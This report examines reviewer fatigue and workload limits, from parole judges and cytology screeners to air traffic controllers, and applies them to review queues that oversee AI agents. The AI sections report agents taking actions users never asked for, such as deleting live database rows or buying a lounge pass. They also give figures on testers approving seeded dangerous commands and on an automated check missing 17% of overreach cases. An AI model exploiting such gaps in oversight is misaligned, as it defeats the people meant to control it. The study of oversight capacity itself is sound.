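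People may also react to tiredness in opposite ways. For *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* (2026), Schiessl, Herrmann and colleagues interviewed 19 doctors at a German hospital. Some said they became more impulsive when tired, while others said they put decisions off or left them to the next shift. In a log, the two reactions could cancel out. The doctors felt that tiredness least affected decisions in emergencies, which follow rehearsed routines, and most affected decisions likely to create a lot of further work. These are impressions, not measurements of performance, but they suggest tracking how often reviewers postpone a case or hand it off, which a tally of approvals and blocks leaves out.

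### When one decision affects the next

Decisions can also depend on the previous case. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016). After deciding one way, all three groups were less likely to decide the same way in the next case, regardless of its merits. The likely reason is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance evens itself out quickly. A judge who has just granted asylum twice may think a third deserving applicant in a row is unlikely, and look harder for reasons to refuse.

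One case can also push the next decision in the same direction. Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor hygiene. Meier and colleagues found that parole judges were more likely to release a prisoner if they had released the one before, although this could also happen if similar prisoners arrived together.

This kind of error need not grow during a shift. A reviewer might block 50% of borderline answers overall, but 45% after a block and 55% after an approval. The reviewer's average could be the same at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., so a chart of block rates by hour would not reveal the error, even though users with identical answers were treated differently depending on the reviewer's previous decision.

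Rest may do little to reduce the influence of one case on the next, because tiredness does not cause it. Chen and colleagues found that the effect was stronger when cases followed each other closely, so a pause might weaken the link between the cases on either side of it, but not between the cases that come later. The order of cases probably matters more. If software groups similar cases so that reviewers switch topics less often, a run of obvious violations could make the next doubtful case look either harmless by comparison or like another violation. Mixing the order at random does not remove the influence, but it prevents the same kind of case from always being affected. It also lets a team measure the influence by comparing decisions on similar doubtful cases that followed a block with decisions on those that followed an approval.

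### Checking a queue's own logs

Nurses on the Swedish helpline gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues put this down mainly to who calls and when, and to the opening hours of ordinary clinics, though the log alone could easily suggest fatigue.

A queue's block rate can rise over a shift even if its reviewers' standards stay the same. For example, reviewers might always block 4% of ordinary answers and 12% of answers about medicines. If medicines make up a tenth of the queue in the morning and half of it in the evening, the overall block rate rises from 4.8% to 8%. Comparing block rates within each category removes this effect, but cases within a category may also get harder as the day goes on.

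Staggered shifts offer a better comparison if the software assigns cases at random. At two in the afternoon, a reviewer who started at eight and one who started at one are then seeing the same kinds of cases. The same people should work both shifts over the weeks, as the Swedish nurses did. Otherwise, the comparison may only show that early risers are stricter. Detecting a change in the block rate from 5% to 6% takes about 8,100 decisions in each group. If the queue receives 150 cases an hour, split evenly between the two groups, and the shifts overlap for two hours a day, collecting that many takes 54 working days.

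The log also has to record how cases reach reviewers. If people can skip a long case before lunch, the last cases of the morning will be short and the first ones of the afternoon long, as in Glöckner's simulation. A team can check for this by recording skips and plotting case length against position in the session. Data from late positions need particular caution, because only fast reviewers, or reviewers on busy days, reach a hundredth case. Comparing sessions of similar length helps, as with the mammogram readers.

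Breaks that reviewers choose themselves cause a similar problem. Someone who stops after an upsetting case, or whenever concentration slips, will have a poor record just before breaks even if resting has no effect. A small experiment can avoid this by using the software to randomly assign each reviewer a ten-minute break after either 40 or 60 minutes. Between minutes 50 and 60, half of the team will have just rested and the other half will still be on its first stretch, and which half a reviewer is in won't depend on how they felt.

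A change in how often reviewers block doesn't show whether their decisions got worse. The records from the parole boards, both helplines and the Australian doctors show what people chose, but not what the right choices were. To learn whether late decisions are worse, a team needs seeded test cases or a second review of a random sample of early and late decisions. The sample should include approvals as well as blocks, because a reviewer who has become more lenient will make most of the new mistakes by approving things that should have been blocked. The second reviewer should not know the original decision or when it was made, because expecting tired colleagues to make mistakes would probably bias the review.

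## Approval prompts, moderation and labelling: evidence from AI work

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them, so each user was the sole reviewer of a small queue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review these commands. The test used seeded cases, so researchers could count misses, which is not possible from the logs of parole boards and nurse helplines.

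A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. They knew that they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of its automated check, a language model that allows or blocks each action:

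| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check blocked 89%. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. That drop is far steeper than any in the baggage or mammogram records, but breaks could fix little of the problem. If breaks had kept everyone at the early rate, testers would have blocked 17% of commands overall instead of 13.6%, and would still have approved the other 83%.

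### How much the test can bear

Anthropic sells the product and published the result to support a change to it. In a blog post on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) finds the result for humans easy to believe but points out that the check would still have let 11% of the commands through.

The testers were also not protecting their own code. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have approved a destructive command because they saw nothing worth saving. Developers working on their own projects might therefore block more than 13.6%. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

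The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading gets through more prompts in the same time, so they are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Long sessions may also involve different tasks. A fairer analysis would take only testers whose sessions ran past 50 prompts and compare those who saw the dangerous command early with those who saw it late.

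Even if each person's performance did decline, fatigue might not be the cause. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had seen dozens of safe commands and no dangerous ones, the condition that produces the prevalence effect. A third of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful with prompts over time, and they mostly attributed this to familiarity.

The testers' answers to the harmless prompts would help separate these explanations. Suppose they rejected 3% of harmless prompts early on. If they later stopped reading about 70% of prompts, their rejection rates would fall by the same proportion, to 5% for dangerous commands and 0.9% for harmless ones. If they kept reading but judged less well, they would still reject about 3% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's article reports the testers' hit rate but not their false alarm rate (how often they rejected harmless prompts),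 and calculating d′ requires both.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer who switches to checking each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more chances to damage a live database, however carefully people review the agent's actions.

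### Single prompts and whole plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for the work ahead. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people approve single commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot establish that, because approving 97% of prompts is correct if 97% of them are harmless. Users may also reject a harmless plan simply because they want a different method. The two percentages measure how often people object, but it is unclear how often they should.

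Still, people probably review a plan more closely than a command, because a plan describes the work in plain language, while a command often hides its effect. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved prompts that gave too little information for a sound decision. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which even a rested reviewer cannot see in the prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, about a third of practitioners said they skimmed requests, and one complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

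Users usually review plans before the work starts, when they are fresh, so rest may explain part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session still approved it five times out of six. Asking for fewer, larger decisions looks like a better remedy than rest, though none of these studies had the same people judge the same danger both in a plan and as a single command.

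Reducing the number of prompts is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on every action. A second group had a model that allowed eight routine actions and prompted participants about the other ten. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

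| Arrangement | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time on decisions and rule-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model handles routine actions | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules beforehand | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules saw 40% fewer prompts than people asked to approve every action, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach (uncertainty range 8 to 32 points). They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Setting rules may have made people feel already protected, but the experiment cannot show why they approved more.

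The group with the model is relevant to triage because its prompts left out the routine actions, which raised the share of unrequested ones from 39% to 70%. Participants in this group blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions, although the higher share should have made them more suspicious if prevalence were all that mattered. The difference could be chance. Participants spent only about two minutes on these decisions, and the whole study took about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up. Many may also have wanted some of the "overreach", since 30 of the 34 people who approved every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

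### What replaced the prompts

Anthropic responded to its results by taking most of the decisions away from the user. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans started in "auto mode", where the automated check replaced the prompts. In practice, the alternative was often no review, since a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off.

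Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version of the system sorted actions. Actions that could not change anything, such as reading a file, went ahead without a check. So did edits inside the project folder, because the user could review them later through version control. Nearly all other actions went through a two-step check. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, gave a yes or no. If it blocked an action, the model reasoned through the case before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second step cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of those misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

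When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, the earlier version ends the session.

This rule brings in a person when something seems to be going wrong, regardless of how long that person has been working. At a wrongful block rate of 0.4%, 20 wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 checked actions, so reaching 20 blocks usually means the session is atypical. The prompts that follow should contain more real problems than ordinary prompts, which may keep the reviewer alert. Three blocks in a row are weaker evidence, because an agent that tries several versions of one harmless action can be wrongly blocked each time for the same reason.

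The return to manual approval gives the user the same kind of prompt that testers mostly approved without noticing the danger. The user may also have lost track of the work by then, since Vorwerck reports that the agent now runs nine times longer between interruptions. Neither company account includes a test of how well people judge commands after such a return. A summary of the blocked actions, with a single decision about whether to continue, might work better than another run of prompts.

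Some customers in Vorwerck's article divide the work by its consequences instead. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, uses auto mode for his own code but reads each review the agent writes of a colleague's work before it goes out. An engineering manager at Garner Health does not let the check approve messages to other people. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These customers agreed to appear in the seller's publicity, so their examples show how careful users can divide the work but are not evidence of what most users do.

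*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling paper, gives the general argument for sending people fewer cases. If every escalation makes the reviewer a little more likely to approve by reflex, a system that escalates more can be less safe. As a rough illustration using figures from Anthropic's test, suppose the chance of blocking a dangerous command falls steadily from 17% to 5% over a session of 60 prompts, and the command is equally likely to appear at any point. The user then blocks it about 11% of the time. If a filter sends on only the ten riskiest prompts and the user's blocking rate stays at 17%, the filter can wrongly release up to a third of the dangerous commands before the user is worse off than when reviewing all 60 prompts. This assumes that the number of prompts causes the decline, which the test did not establish. The example also starts from a very poor reviewer. If the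 reviewer caught 90% at first and 80% at the end, the filter could wrongly release only about one dangerous command in 18 before the user was worse off.

### Code review under a growing load

Reviewers of AI-written code have more time for each decision, and their records cover months rather than minutes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 802 developers submitted 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

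The share of changes that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, as if each person could do only a fixed amount of close reading, although a comment is only a rough sign of it. Nobody had set this apparent decision cap or decided which changes would get that attention. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer look at.

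Older advice on code review limits each sitting. The best-known version, from the code review software company SmartBear, recommends reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It draws on a study of reviews at Cisco in the 2000s. The median change at He and colleagues' company grew from 35 lines to 61, and at 61 lines a reviewer following this advice would pause after three to seven typical changes. These limits were meant for people reviewing code written by other people, and they don't reduce the total number of changes waiting for review.

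Approval rates can also drift more slowly, over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while line-by-line comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical size of the code changes stayed the same. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

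Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. Better code from the agents would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and all the main agents received updates during the study. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against better code as the whole explanation, but the researchers had no measure of code quality.

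If habituation is the cause, a ten-minute break will not fix it, because the habit takes months to form. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too much of an agent's code, and rechecking long runs of approvals. Rotation would take reviewers off an agent's work for weeks, and the team would lose some of what they had learned about that agent's typical mistakes. The study did not test whether reviewers check code more carefully after time away.

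Review rates also seem to depend on who runs the agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. About 80% of changes without visible AI involvement received a human review throughout the period. For people who run many agents at once, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024, before the tools arrived, to below 30%. Part of the gap between the two groups therefore reflects how these people already worked.

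### Moderators and labellers: limits that protect health

Content moderators work in queues much like those around a chatbot. In *The People Behind the Screens* (June 2025), UNI Global Union, the international federation of service unions, asks companies to limit moderators' work on the most disturbing material to one hour a day and five hours a week. Moderators would spend the rest of their time on less graphic or less demanding work, and would have no quotas for the disturbing material. The union surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40. It justifies the limits by comparing moderators to emergency workers, who also face repeated trauma, and does not claim that the limits make decisions more accurate.

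Measures meant to improve accuracy can damage moderators' health. One team leader gave all the sexually explicit material to a single moderator, who was thought to be the best at judging it. When moderators judged a video wrongly, some companies made them rewatch it until they judged it correctly. Specialisation and repetition are ordinary ways to improve performance, but here they increased the exposure that the union wants to limit.

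Protective measures can also make moderators slower or less accurate. Blurring makes images less distressing, but moderators told the union that they had to remove it to see the details their labels required. Blurring slowed them down and hurt their performance scores, so many worked without it. A company that wants moderators to use blurring has to allow more time for each case.

The working conditions described in the interviews leave little room for any of these measures. A moderator in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year and that people watched at two or three times normal speed and skipped meals and toilet breaks. Some moderators earned up to half their pay from productivity bonuses. Two could switch off disturbing content, but they then received few or no tasks and were not paid for the time. A rule that merely permits breaks will do little for workers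 who lose money by resting. A union that campaigns on the issue gathered these individual accounts, and they do not show how common the conditions are. Gill's *Big Tech Moderators Unite to Fight Trauma* reports that when moderators presented the demands, the contractor Telus replied that it already complied, and Meta said that it audits its contractors' on-site support.

Court settlements have produced firmer commitments. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States, without admitting wrongdoing (NPR, 2020). According to Tubefilter (2020), the company had to let all moderators watch graphic videos in black and white with the sound off by the end of 2021. It also had to provide weekly individual counselling, monthly group sessions, and access to a counsellor within 24 hours in a crisis. The workplace changes covered all of Facebook's moderation in the United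 States, according to Androvett's *Content Moderators Reach Class Settlement with Facebook for $52 Million*, a statement from the moderators' side. YouTube reached a smaller settlement in 2022, with about $4.3 million in payments and $3.9 million in changes to working conditions, according to Impact Fund's *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands*. Counselling and muted video may make the work bearable for longer, but they do not reduce the number of decisions moderators make in a day.

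OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, recommends limits on exposure, rotation between neutral and sensitive material, and frequent mandatory breaks away from the screen, but leaves employers to set the hours. It also notes that EU safety law generally does not protect self-employed reviewers, including many who work through online platforms.

An employer can adopt the one-hour limit without waiting for evidence about accuracy, just as noise limits do not depend on whether people work more accurately in quiet. The number of reviewers needed depends on how much of the queue is disturbing. In the earlier example of 1,200 three-minute cases a day, nine reviewers at one hour each could handle 180 disturbing cases, or 15% of the queue. A 30% share would require 18 reviewers, though they could spend their other seven hours on different work.

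It is unclear whether the limit would also improve decisions. A moderator in Türkiye told the union that after enough violent videos they no longer reacted to anything. Someone in that state might demand stronger evidence before removing a post, or apply the written rules more consistently than a shocked newcomer. Seeded test cases could settle this, provided they do not add to the disturbing material moderators have to watch.

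Data labellers, who mark up the examples that AI systems learn from, have fewer documented limits. A UNI Global Union official quoted by UN News (2026) said that labellers and moderators describe "extreme pressure, constant monitoring, low wages and mental health harms". These accounts are a reason to investigate their quotas, but they don't include a number that a designer could use to set a limit.

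### Who reviews flagged accounts

AI companies also run their own review queues for users whose conversations or coding sessions look dangerous. Anthropic's August article mentions that a safety pipeline flags sessions for review, and that a model graded the flagged sessions for the comparison of harm. It does not state how many human reviewers there are, how many cases each decides in a day, how long they work without a break or how often they miss a seeded case. Such figures are unlikely to appear in an article about a coding product, so their absence is weak evidence about what Anthropic or other laboratories disclose elsewhere.

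Social media companies have withheld figures about their reviewers for longer than AI laboratories have. OSHwiki cites investigators who found that no major platform would say how many reviewers its outsourcing firms employ. A headcount alone would not be enough to judge a laboratory's review. Fifty people who each decide 40 cases a day make as many decisions as five people who each decide 400, but have ten times as long for each one.

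## Limits set by rule: cervical slides, air traffic control and AI oversight

US law limits how many cervical smears one person may screen in a day. The job is much like working through a review queue. A screener, called a cytotechnologist, searches each slide for abnormal cells, passes the normal slides and sends the doubtful ones to a pathologist. More than nine slides in ten are normal, and usually nobody rechecks a slide the screener has passed.

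The limit followed a November 1987 *Wall Street Journal* report on "Pap mills", cheap laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. According to Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the report opened the way to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Before the amendments, some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

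The current rule is section 493.1274 of the federal health regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in any 24 hours, counting their work at every laboratory, and they must spread the 100 over at least eight hours. Anyone who screens for less time gets a proportionate limit:

maximum slides = hours of screening × 100 / 8

This gives 50 slides in four hours, or one every 4.8 minutes. A laboratory that checks only the daily total can therefore break the rule without noticing.

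Under the regulation, 100 slides is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months. Performance is judged mainly by a recheck of at least 10% of the cases the screener called negative. The sample must include patients at higher risk, and the laboratory may not report results for the sampled cases until the recheck is complete.

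The figure of 100 did not come from research. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on cytology, told Paxton that the original numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing". But she considers workload limits one of the main reasons cervical screening has improved since 1988, and thinks they have been much more effective than the proficiency tests introduced with them.

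Some jurisdictions set lower limits. California allows 80 slides a day, and the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed the same limit for cervical slides. PathologyOutlines, an online reference for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the United Kingdom. This threefold difference between rich countries suggests that the limits reflect staffing and custom at least as much as human attention.

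### Half a slide

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a system that picks out 22 small areas of a slide for the screener to check. If all 22 look normal, the screener can pass the slide, but otherwise has to examine the whole slide. The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with this system, and in 2010 it clarified how to count them. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected areas, and as one and a half if a full examination follows.

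If a screener reads N slides and fully examines a share f of them, the count is

N × (0.5 + f)

A screener who fully examines 25% of slides can read 133 before reaching the limit of 100, while one who fully examines only 10% can read 167. The formula is meant to reflect effort, but it also lets screeners read more slides if they fully examine fewer of them. An AI review queue that counted quick approvals as half a case and full investigations as one and a half would have the same flaw.

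The higher limit rested on weak evidence. In *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, a presentation to a federal advisory committee, Elsheikh (2012) pointed out that the manufacturer had calculated the highest average in its trial, 230 slides a day, by scaling up to eight hours the output of someone who screened for only 4.2 hours a day. This assumes that people neither tire nor take breaks. Elsheikh also calculated that a limit of 200 slides a day leaves 144 seconds per slide, of which handling the slide and using the computer take 91. The remaining 53 seconds allow 2.4 seconds for each of the 22 areas.

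The half-slide count now also applies to slides screened with AI. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the instructions for a system that shows screeners a gallery of suspicious cells, sets a limit of 200 cases a day. In Hologic's trial, reviewers caught 81.5% of high-grade abnormalities with the AI and 74.0% with a microscope alone, but false alarms rose from 2.8% to 5.2% with the AI. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.5 for both methods, so the AI seems to have made reviewers more willing to flag slides without improving their ability to tell abnormal slides from normal ones.

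Hologic also compared the speed and accuracy of the 12 screeners in the trial and found almost no relationship. The fastest typically took 46 seconds per case, caught 92% of abnormal slides and wrongly flagged 6% of normal ones. The slowest took 148 seconds, caught 98% and wrongly flagged 27%. But comparing different people doesn't show how speeding up affects each of them, because a skilled screener may be both quick and accurate and still get worse when told to go faster.

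### Making the same people work faster

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested that in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*. Three screeners at a laboratory in Indiana used the system with 22 areas for eight weeks. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to read about 15% more than that, but stressed that this was not a quota. Other staff rescreened every slide.

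| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Known abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in misses could be due to chance, but the fall in abnormal findings probably is not. The counts for the individual screeners add up to 8.6% at the fastest pace, which makes the fall a little smaller. Among the slides the screeners called mildly atypical, the share with a high-risk virus rose from 48% to 59%, which suggests that they had stopped flagging the less obvious cases. In interviews, they confirmed that they had raised their threshold and ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide.

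The screeners' daily screening time fell from 7.3 hours to 6.7 because they ran out of slides. The loss came from spending less time on each case, so it is evidence for limiting pace but only weak evidence about fatigue late in a shift. However, they also complained of reading so many slides that they sometimes could not tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier, which does sound like failing attention.

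Three people are a very small sample, and none of them stayed at the usual pace for comparison. But a second study, by Levi and colleagues, used the same design at another laboratory with a different imaging system. Elsheikh reports that when the three screeners in that study went from 77 slides a day to 114, abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%.

All of these paces were legal. Under the FDA's counting method, 118 slides with 20.1% examined in full count as 83, well below the limit of 100, and the usual pace counts as 66. For Levi's screeners, the figures are about 67 and 79. In both studies, accuracy seems to have dropped somewhere between 66 and 83 counted slides a day.

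An American Society of Cytopathology task force chaired by Elsheikh recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 counted slides per screener. It also recommended a minimum of 15% full examinations, which limits the incentive to skip them. Screeners should work at the microscope for no more than seven hours a day, with two paid 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. They may not use the breaks for data entry or quality checks, according to CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists. Airport screeners, by contrast, may spend their time away from the images searching bags by hand. Elsheikh (2015) warned that the workloads the FDA had approved might put patients at risk, but the federal limit is still 100.

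Slower screening without imaging aids may work even better. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* compared three large trials and found that people detected atypical cells better than the automated systems did when they screened for under six hours a day, read no more than 50 slides and spent at least six minutes on each. The three conditions occurred together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

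Recent records from a laboratory in Dallas look more reassuring. In *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analysed 512,177 cases from before and after the laboratory adopted Hologic's AI system. Screeners' daily caseload rose from 74.5 to 94.7, yet the share of abnormal results also rose, from 4.9% to 6.4%. One of the five researchers works for Hologic. The records do not show how many abnormal slides the screeners missed. If the AI lowers the threshold for flagging, as it seems to have done in the trial, some of the extra findings will be false alarms.

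### How a ceiling becomes a target

The Dallas laboratory used the time it saved to handle the same volume with 8.1 screeners a day instead of 10.4, rather than to let people look longer at each case. That was reasonable during a shortage of screeners, but it shows how employers can turn any gain in speed into a larger workload when the limit rises with each new tool.

Personal limits were supposed to prevent this. Yet Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, estimated in Paxton's article that supervisors had set the limit at the legal maximum for 95% to 99% of screeners. Moriarty repeated rumours that managers told staff they could not leave until they had read all 200 slides. Reading them over a longer day would have kept the hourly rate legal.

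People also set targets for themselves. The screeners in Elsheikh's experiment turned an optional goal into a quota, and two of them used a timer to keep up. They stopped sharing difficult cases with colleagues because it took too long. They also felt guilty about thinking less about the patients.

Another reason supervisors leave everyone at the maximum may be that the required recheck reveals little about any one person. Suppose a screener reads 80 slides a day for 120 working days, 7% of the slides are abnormal, and the screener misses a tenth of those. That makes 67 missed slides in six months. A random recheck of 10% of the negatives would include about seven of them. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening catches only 30% of missed abnormalities, so the supervisor would learn of about two. If the screener missed twice as many, the supervisor would learn of about four,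 a difference that could easily be luck. Including high-risk patients in the recheck improves the yield, but probably not enough to justify limiting one person to 80 slides a day and another to 95.

In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a consultant's comment to the same federal committee, Gill (2012) argued that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the number was not enough. Moriarty proposed that a laboratory first decide what hit rate it wants, then find the pace at which its screeners achieve it, and set the limit there.

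### Hours at the radar screen

The rules for air traffic controllers limit time rather than the number of decisions, because nobody could sensibly count the decisions controllers constantly make. One instruction may affect several aircraft, and deciding to do nothing is also a decision.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists eight things that every air traffic control roster must specify, including the longest time at work without a break, the ratio of duty to breaks, the minimum rest between duties and the number of night duties in a row. EU law leaves the values for all eight to the organisations that provide air traffic control. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines on Fatigue Management in ATC Rostering Systems* (2023) recommends figures based mostly on studies of busy centres that handle aircraft in cruise, and advises a safety assessment before a provider departs from them.

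Britain kept the EU regulation after leaving the EU. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Policy on Fatigue and Air Traffic Controllers' Rostering System(s)* (2021), before the regulation applied Britain used a scheme of fixed hours, which the regulator had introduced after finding that controllers were working too long and that some shift patterns could cause fatigue. Under that scheme, controllers normally worked at most two hours before a break of at least 30 minutes. *Guidelines to reduce fatigue in operational environment*, from South Africa's air traffic control provider, ATNS, gives the same two figures and allows three hours at a stretch in units with long periods of light traffic. Under their union's contract, US controllers also normally work no more than two hours without a break.

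On its own, a rule requiring a 30-minute break after every two hours of work still allows eight hours of control in a ten-hour duty. This is why EUROCONTROL treats the eight limits as parts of one system, in which a roster that is demanding in one respect should be easier in another.

Time limits also do not control how much work arrives. When an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, one controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, a job that two people usually shared at that hour. Air traffic managers can protect a controller's attention during busy periods by splitting the position in two or slowing the traffic, whereas a break an hour later would not reduce the load at the time.

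### Rest between shifts

The main changes in US rules since 2024 concern sleep. After a series of near collisions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked three sleep scientists to study air traffic controllers' fatigue. At the time, controllers could start a shift as little as eight hours after their last one ended, and many worked six days a week, according to CNN's *FAA to increase time off between air traffic controller shifts* (2024). In a directive, the FAA (2024) summarised the panel's advice as 10 to 12 hours off before every shift, and possibly more before night shifts.

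The panel also wanted to abolish a common schedule called the 2-2-1. Robards, writing for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, describes it as two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and then a night shift. Each change of shift leaves the controller less time to sleep than a regular schedule would, and the night shift can begin on the same day a morning shift ends.

In April 2024 the FAA's head announced that controllers would get at least 10 hours off between shifts and 12 before a midnight shift. Their union, NATCA, had complained about fatigue for years but opposed introducing the rule immediately. AVweb's *FAA Announces Revised Air Traffic Controller Rest Guidelines* reports that the union feared staff shortages and more overtime, which would cancel the benefit. In July the FAA and the union agreed to apply the rules in the next year's schedules and to add 12 hours off after a midnight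 shift.

A year later, the FAA cut the rest required before a midnight shift from 12 hours back to ten to make busy evenings easier to staff, according to FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*. The other limits stayed. NATCA (2025) told its members that there was no quick solution to the shortage of controllers. The FAA's *GENOT N JO 7210.966 Basic Watch Schedule* (2025) currently requires 12 hours of rest after a midnight shift. The notice expires on 31 December 2026, but the agency can renew the requirement or write it into a permanent order.

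If a midnight shift starts at 11 p.m., the current rule of ten hours' rest means that the morning shift before it must end by 1 p.m., so an eight-hour shift can start at 5 a.m. Under the stricter rule of 12 hours, it would have to start at 3 a.m., which few people would call a morning shift. The stricter rule would therefore have made it almost impossible to work a full morning shift and a midnight shift on the same day, while the current one still allows it. Controllers who work both must sleep in the afternoon, when the body clock makes sleep difficult.

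### Fatigue risk management

Ten hours off in the daytime and ten hours off at night satisfy the same rule but do not give people the same amount of sleep. Fatigue risk management tries to deal with such differences by monitoring fatigue itself. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Fatigue in air traffic management* describes the basic duties of British providers. Providers must have a policy on controllers' fatigue and teach staff how to prevent it. They should also make fatigue easy to report, investigate the reports and use the findings to review rosters. EASA's (2024) study of controllers' fatigue starts from the premise that some fatigue is inevitable and that providers have to manage it.

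Fuller systems add a mathematical model of sleep, usually one that combines two processes. Pressure to sleep builds while someone is awake and falls while they sleep, and the body clock raises and lowers alertness over about 24 hours, with its lowest point in the early morning. A planner enters a roster and an estimate of when people will sleep, and the model predicts their alertness at each hour. The planner can then move a shift or add a break, and compare the predictions with fatigue reports, sleep diaries or wristband readings.

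These models predict an average person's alertness and mostly ignore the work. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's definition of fatigue includes the effects of workload as well as lost sleep and time of day, but a model with only two processes predicts the same alertness for a controller who handles five aircraft and one who handles 20. For an AI review queue, a sleep model could show that the 4 a.m. shift needs more second readings, but not whether a reviewer should stop after 80 cases or 160.

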